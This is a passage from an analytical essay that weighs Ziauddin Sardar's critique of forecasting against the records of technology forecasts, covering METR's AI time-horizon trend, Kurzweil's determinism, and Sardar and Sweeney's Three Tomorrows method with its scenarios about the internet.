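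Even an accurate forecast of the horizon would leave out much of what an employer wants to know. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR trend could still be accurate, but a forecaster who uses it to predict what offices will do with AI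 also needs to forecast how well test results carry over to ordinary work.

### How this bears on Sardar's claims

The record counts against Sardar's view that old-fashioned predictions have no value when change is rapid and abrupt. Rapid change need not be abrupt, and a quantity that doubles on a regular schedule can be easier to forecast than one that barely moves for years and then jumps. Computing changed extremely fast after 1967, and it was the field Kahn and Wiener forecast best. With AI, a formula containing only a starting value and a doubling time came within a factor of four over 20 months, despite leaving out nearly all the connections that Sardar stresses in his argument from complexity. The petrol protest of 2000 was abrupt, and none of this evidence suggests that anyone could have predicted it.

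Sardar's doubts about probabilities are better supported on some questions than on others. A minister who relied on the 2.3 per cent forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad would have been badly unprepared. Yet the forecasters did far better overall than the public, so their probabilities contained useful information. There is much less evidence for judging forecasts of the distant future. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on risks by 2100, so a good record over three years gives little reason to trust one person's estimate for 2100 over another's.

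Accuracy scores don't measure the neglect of non-Western concerns, which is the complaint in Sardar's 1999 volume. Albright's judges could mark only the innovations that Kahn and Wiener had listed. If the two men had overlooked the invention that would matter most to a farmer in Bengal, their score would have been the same.

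## Does technology decide the future, or are several futures open?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must follow. If this is true, a good technological forecast contains most of what anyone needs to know about the future, and mapping alternatives has little point. Sardar's publisher takes the opposite view when it refers to alternative paths, but its description of the 2013 book contains no claim about any particular technology. Elsewhere, Sardar wrote about technology more warmly than his attacks on forecasting might suggest. In 1988 he published *Information and the Muslim World*, a strategy for the twenty-first century. Metafuture's *Islam, Postmodernism, and Other Futures*, a review of his collected writings, also lists work on how new information technologies could remake Muslim societies.

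### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made a bold case for determinism in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so each advance makes the next come sooner. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but by then engineers have strong reasons to find a replacement, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil therefore expects the computing power that a dollar buys to keep growing exponentially. By his figures, it grew through the Depression and the Second World War, which suggests that governments have little influence over it. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns and expects it to lead to the Singularity, a period of change so rapid "that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (page 7), after which he sees no distinction between human and machine (page 9).

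Competition strengthens the argument that technology decides the future. A chip company that stops improving its products loses customers to one that keeps improving, and a country that bans a line of research may see its scientists move abroad. Although everyone involved chooses freely, competition may keep them all on the same path.

In *Googling the Future*, Horner quotes these passages from Kurzweil and objects that Kurzweil ignores the factors that limit growth and mistakes a possibly temporary trend for a law of history. Kurzweil can answer that a new technology has taken over each time an old one reached its limits. But he has only a handful of such replacements to go on, and they don't guarantee another. Horner then goes much too far in calling technological forecasting an "essentially fraudulent" activity, since Kahn and Wiener had a good record on computing.

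Horner objects on ethical grounds that Kurzweil's talk of what *will* happen devalues human choice. But a correct prediction doesn't take away anyone's freedom. A baker may correctly predict tomorrow's sales to within a few loaves, and every customer is still free to stay at home. Forecasts do harm when people accept a forecast of something they could have prevented and stop trying to prevent it.

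Kurzweil claims that computing will keep getting cheaper at an accelerating rate and that this determines how people will live. The evidence for the second claim is far weaker. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum and it never opened. France, with the same technology available, gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. But a government can stop a reactor much more easily than software that anyone can copy, so determinism may be closer to the truth for computing than for nuclear power.

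Even a smooth trend may result partly from planning. From the 1990s, chipmakers published shared roadmaps with targets for each generation of chips and worked to meet them. *A History of the Future*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the historian Peter Bowler, gives an older example. Many people anticipated television, and Bowler writes of "prophecy driving or at least encouraging innovation". Prophecy alone was not enough, since flying boats and airships long looked more promising than the wheeled aeroplanes that largely replaced them.

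If forecasts can influence events, it matters who makes them. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) advises people who hear an alarming prediction about AI to ask what data it is based on and who gains if the public believes it. She complains that one remark from a technology executive whose company is about to go public can change the global conversation. Her questions are sensible, but a person with a financial interest can still be right, and may have the best data. Véliz also calls humanity's record of predicting disruptive technology abysmal. The 2022 forecasting tournament supports her on AI, but its forecasters underestimated AI progress, so their record should not reassure anyone who hopes the alarming predictions are exaggerated.

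### How one picture of the future crowds out others

Sardar's main reply to determinism is that forecasting lets one culture's picture of the future crowd out those of others, which he calls the colonisation of the future. In *Rescuing All Our Futures* (1999), Sardar and his contributors describe the future as the last frontier where non-Western societies are still free to imagine lives based on their own worldviews. They argue that the field's preoccupation with forecasting and technology puts this freedom at risk. In a passage that Kulinich quotes, Sardar says that forecasting "simply ends up by projecting the (selected) past", along with an often privileged present, onto a straight line. Globalisation then promotes one idea of how to live at the expense of the rest.

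In his 1993 essay, Sardar wrote that futurists in the 1980s treated a new wave of information technology, biotechnology and farming methods as inevitable, and developed elaborate forecasting techniques. He believed the purpose was to preserve Western control. He named this habit "the Columbus affliction", after the explorer who sailed from a troubled Europe to find new places to exploit.

His best evidence is *What Futurists Believe*, a study by Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt. They recruited ten business subscribers and offered them a list of 125 futurists, whom they judged mainly by their relevance to corporations. The final 17 were all white men, overwhelmingly American, with an average age of 58. Coates and Jarratt themselves noted that these men had generally ignored women, minorities, religion and "nations and nation groups". One question behind the study was how much mass marketing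 would be possible in the Soviet Union over the next 20 years. The book came out in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up along national lines two years later. Few people of any background foresaw that, but the example suggests that a narrow panel can be less accurate as well as unfair.

Sardar doesn't think futurists can escape the problem by replacing computers with Eastern wisdom. He accuses E. F. Schumacher, who wrote about Buddhist economics, and the physicist Fritjof Capra of "the More syndrome". Thomas More drew on reports of the New World for his *Utopia*, and in Sardar's view these writers likewise borrow from other cultures to repair their own. This leaves Western futurists open to attack both for ignoring non-Western thought and for using it. They can avoid this by including non-Western thinkers who can speak for themselves, and Sardar is right that the standard reference works made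 these thinkers hard to find.

Sardar is less convincing about how forecasts affect governments. He says that the American *Global 2000* report set the priorities of national plans such as Malaysia's Vision 2020. The 1980 report covered population, resources and the environment. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, launched Vision 2020 in 1991 with nine goals, including national unity and strong religious values, and he wanted Malaysia to develop in its own way. He also aimed to double the economy every ten years, so Sardar could fairly say that the plan measured success partly by Western standards. But Mahathir could clearly still imagine a Malaysian future.

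A trend may be predictable while people can still decide how to use the technology and who benefits. The One Laptop per Child project, which Sweeney discusses in *Infectious Connectivity* (2015), reprinted in Sardar's *Postnormal Times Reader*, depended on cheap computers. Uruguay's programme involved 570,000 laptops, and researchers there found no effect on pupils' test scores in reading and mathematics. They noted similar results in Peru, Romania and Nepal. Uruguay's education ministry could not have predicted whether pupils would learn more from even a perfect forecast of laptop prices. The case is also a warning to believers in open futures that several futures can be open without anybody being able to pick one, because the government chose the laptops and still didn't get the results their promoters had expected.

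AI raises the same question about who benefits. In his introduction to the *Reader*, Sardar endorses warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees that digital technology lets very small groups make enormous profits quickly. He adds that AI could destroy many manual and office jobs, and concludes, "So inequality is set to increase further." This is surprisingly determinist for a critic of determinism, because even if AI does replace those workers, governments can still tax the owners' profits or share them out.

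### The Three Tomorrows

In 2016, three years after *Future: All That Matters*, Sardar and the futurist John Sweeney turned the idea of plural futures into a method called the Three Tomorrows. It divides the future into three overlapping zones, each with its own kind of uncertainty and ignorance and a black animal that represents a type of surprise. Because the method came later, it is not evidence of what the book teaches.

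| Tomorrow | Rough reach | Uncertainty | Ignorance | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Present | 5 to 10 years | Surface: people know the direction of change but not its size | Plain: research can cure it | Black elephant |
| Familiar Futures | 10 to 20 years | Shallow: change could go in many directions | Vincible: only time can cure it | Black swan |
| Unthought Futures | Beyond 20 years | Deep: people cannot tell what is happening to the system | Invincible: their own worldview hides the problem | Black jellyfish |

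An analyst starts with the Extended Present by listing the trends that are already under way. Sardar and Sweeney admit that this "smacks of determinism" and accept that accurate forecasts may be possible here, especially of technology. Their example is a magazine editor who boasted that he had predicted Apple's "iWatch" almost four years early. They think he deserves little credit because the trend towards wearable computers was well established. He also got the name wrong, because another company had registered it.

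The analyst then looks for black elephants, events that experts widely predict and other people ignore. Climate change is the main example, since scientists warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. This part of the method depends on forecasting. Sardar and Sweeney say nobody can estimate the probability of events in this zone, yet they define a black elephant as extremely likely.

Familiar Futures are those that people already know from advertising, corporate visions and science fiction. The analyst asks which of these images are influencing society's direction, and what people can learn only by waiting. For example, the effects of genetic engineering on the human body may not show for a generation. Black swans, which even experts don't foresee, belong in this zone and can be good or bad. Sardar and Sweeney wrote that film robots had turned into Google's military robots, such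 as the humanoid Atlas, and forecast that these would be "unleashed in a decade or so". Google sold the company that made Atlas in 2017, and in 2024 the company introduced a new version for factory work. The forecast did badly because the technology advanced but its owners found a different use for it, which supports Sardar and Sweeney's belief in open futures.

For the Unthought Futures, the analyst questions the assumptions behind the earlier analysis and asks which small, ordinary things could grow out of control. In 2013 a mass of jellyfish clogged the cooling-water pipes at the Oskarshamn nuclear plant in Sweden and forced a large reactor to shut down. Black jellyfish are named after such cases, in which something normal amplifies itself until it disrupts a whole system. Sardar and Sweeney think creativity and ethical imagination are the only tools for writing scenarios this far ahead.

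In each zone the analyst also asks which "polylogues" to hold, meaning conversations in which people with very different outlooks take part on their own terms. The method uses these to guard against colonisation, because an assumption invisible to one group may be obvious to another. But Sardar and Sweeney don't say who must be invited, or what to do if the participants can't agree. They report that a British government foresight unit adopted the three animals for its meetings with stakeholders, but not whether its decisions improved.

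### Sweeney's scenarios for the internet

Sweeney's study applies the method to the web's effects on minds and bodies. He begins with Le Roy, New York, where about 20 people, mostly teenage girls at one school, began developing tics and spasms in 2011. The state health department concluded that they had mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread without a physical cause. A 36-year-old nurse who had no direct contact with the pupils developed the same symptoms, apparently after following the story on social media.

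Sweeney's black elephant is small children's use of screens. In a 2013 survey of 2,403 parents, 86 per cent admitted using a smartphone to calm or occupy an upset child, and there were no long-term studies of the effects. His black swan is an armed group that uses social media as a weapon against the nervous system. His black jellyfish is electromagnetic hypersensitivity, a condition in which people feel ill near phones and other devices, though in blinded trials their symptoms do not match their actual exposure. He asks what would happen if 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the world's population had these symptoms.

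From these he writes three scenarios:

- **Extended Present:** a language app for young children becomes a worldwide success in 2018. Thousands of users in 27 countries then develop spasms or become almost catatonic, and angry parents riot.
- **Familiar Futures:** more than ten years later, leaked documents show that a government had funded the manipulative technology behind the app. Hackers stole the data in 2028, soldiers who served in Africa now have strange symptoms, and an extremist group there boasts of new weapons.
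- **Unthought Futures:** extremists threaten New York with an invisible weapon. Thousands of people fall ill from fear, refuse to believe doctors who find nothing wrong, and flee to rural camps that ban electronics.

The dates in the first scenario have passed without such an app. Yet during the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors in several countries reported a surge of teenagers, mostly girls, with sudden tic-like movements, many of whom had been watching TikTok videos of people with tics. Sweeney had quoted a sociologist's warning of such an international outbreak, so he identified a real danger. A health official who read his study in 2015 would have had good reason to watch for clusters of tics but would not have known how likely they were.

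The study is disappointing as a demonstration of plural futures. The second scenario follows from the first, and the third reads like a sequel to both, so Sweeney has written a single story. Nobody in any of the scenarios prevents the harm or finds a good use for the technology. Africa appears only as a battlefield and a source of extremists, the sort of neglect Sardar has criticised since 1993. A single author was unlikely to produce a polylogue. In *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2*, Sardar, Miah and Jordan offer newer ways of building scenarios and involving communities in them.

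### The 2026 introduction

It is safer to treat *An Introduction to Futures Studies* (2026) as a separate book on the same subject than as a new edition of the 2013 book. Its description begins in nearly the same words, but the 2026 book has different publishers and its own ISBN, and neither Sardar's website nor his research centre calls it a revision. Its description mentions neither AI nor any other technology.

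The description of Sardar (2026) changes the wording slightly. It drops the warning that prediction is "always a perilous exercise" and the promise that people can "recover their agency", and presents futures as both "a tool for empowerment" and "an instrument of colonisation". This brings back his charge from the 1990s in a milder form, because it allows that the field can also empower people.

Another book, *Introduction to Islamic Futures Studies*, by Sardar and Mirza Sarajkić, came out at about the same time, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched it in April 2026. Phar (2026), in *Why the world must take futures studies seriously*, praises the book for inviting ordinary people to take part, and contrasts it with bestsellers such as Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, in which an elite interprets the future for everyone else. Anwar's support could help bring these ideas into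 a non-Western government's planning, but a prime minister, like an American futurist, could also choose one future for everybody.
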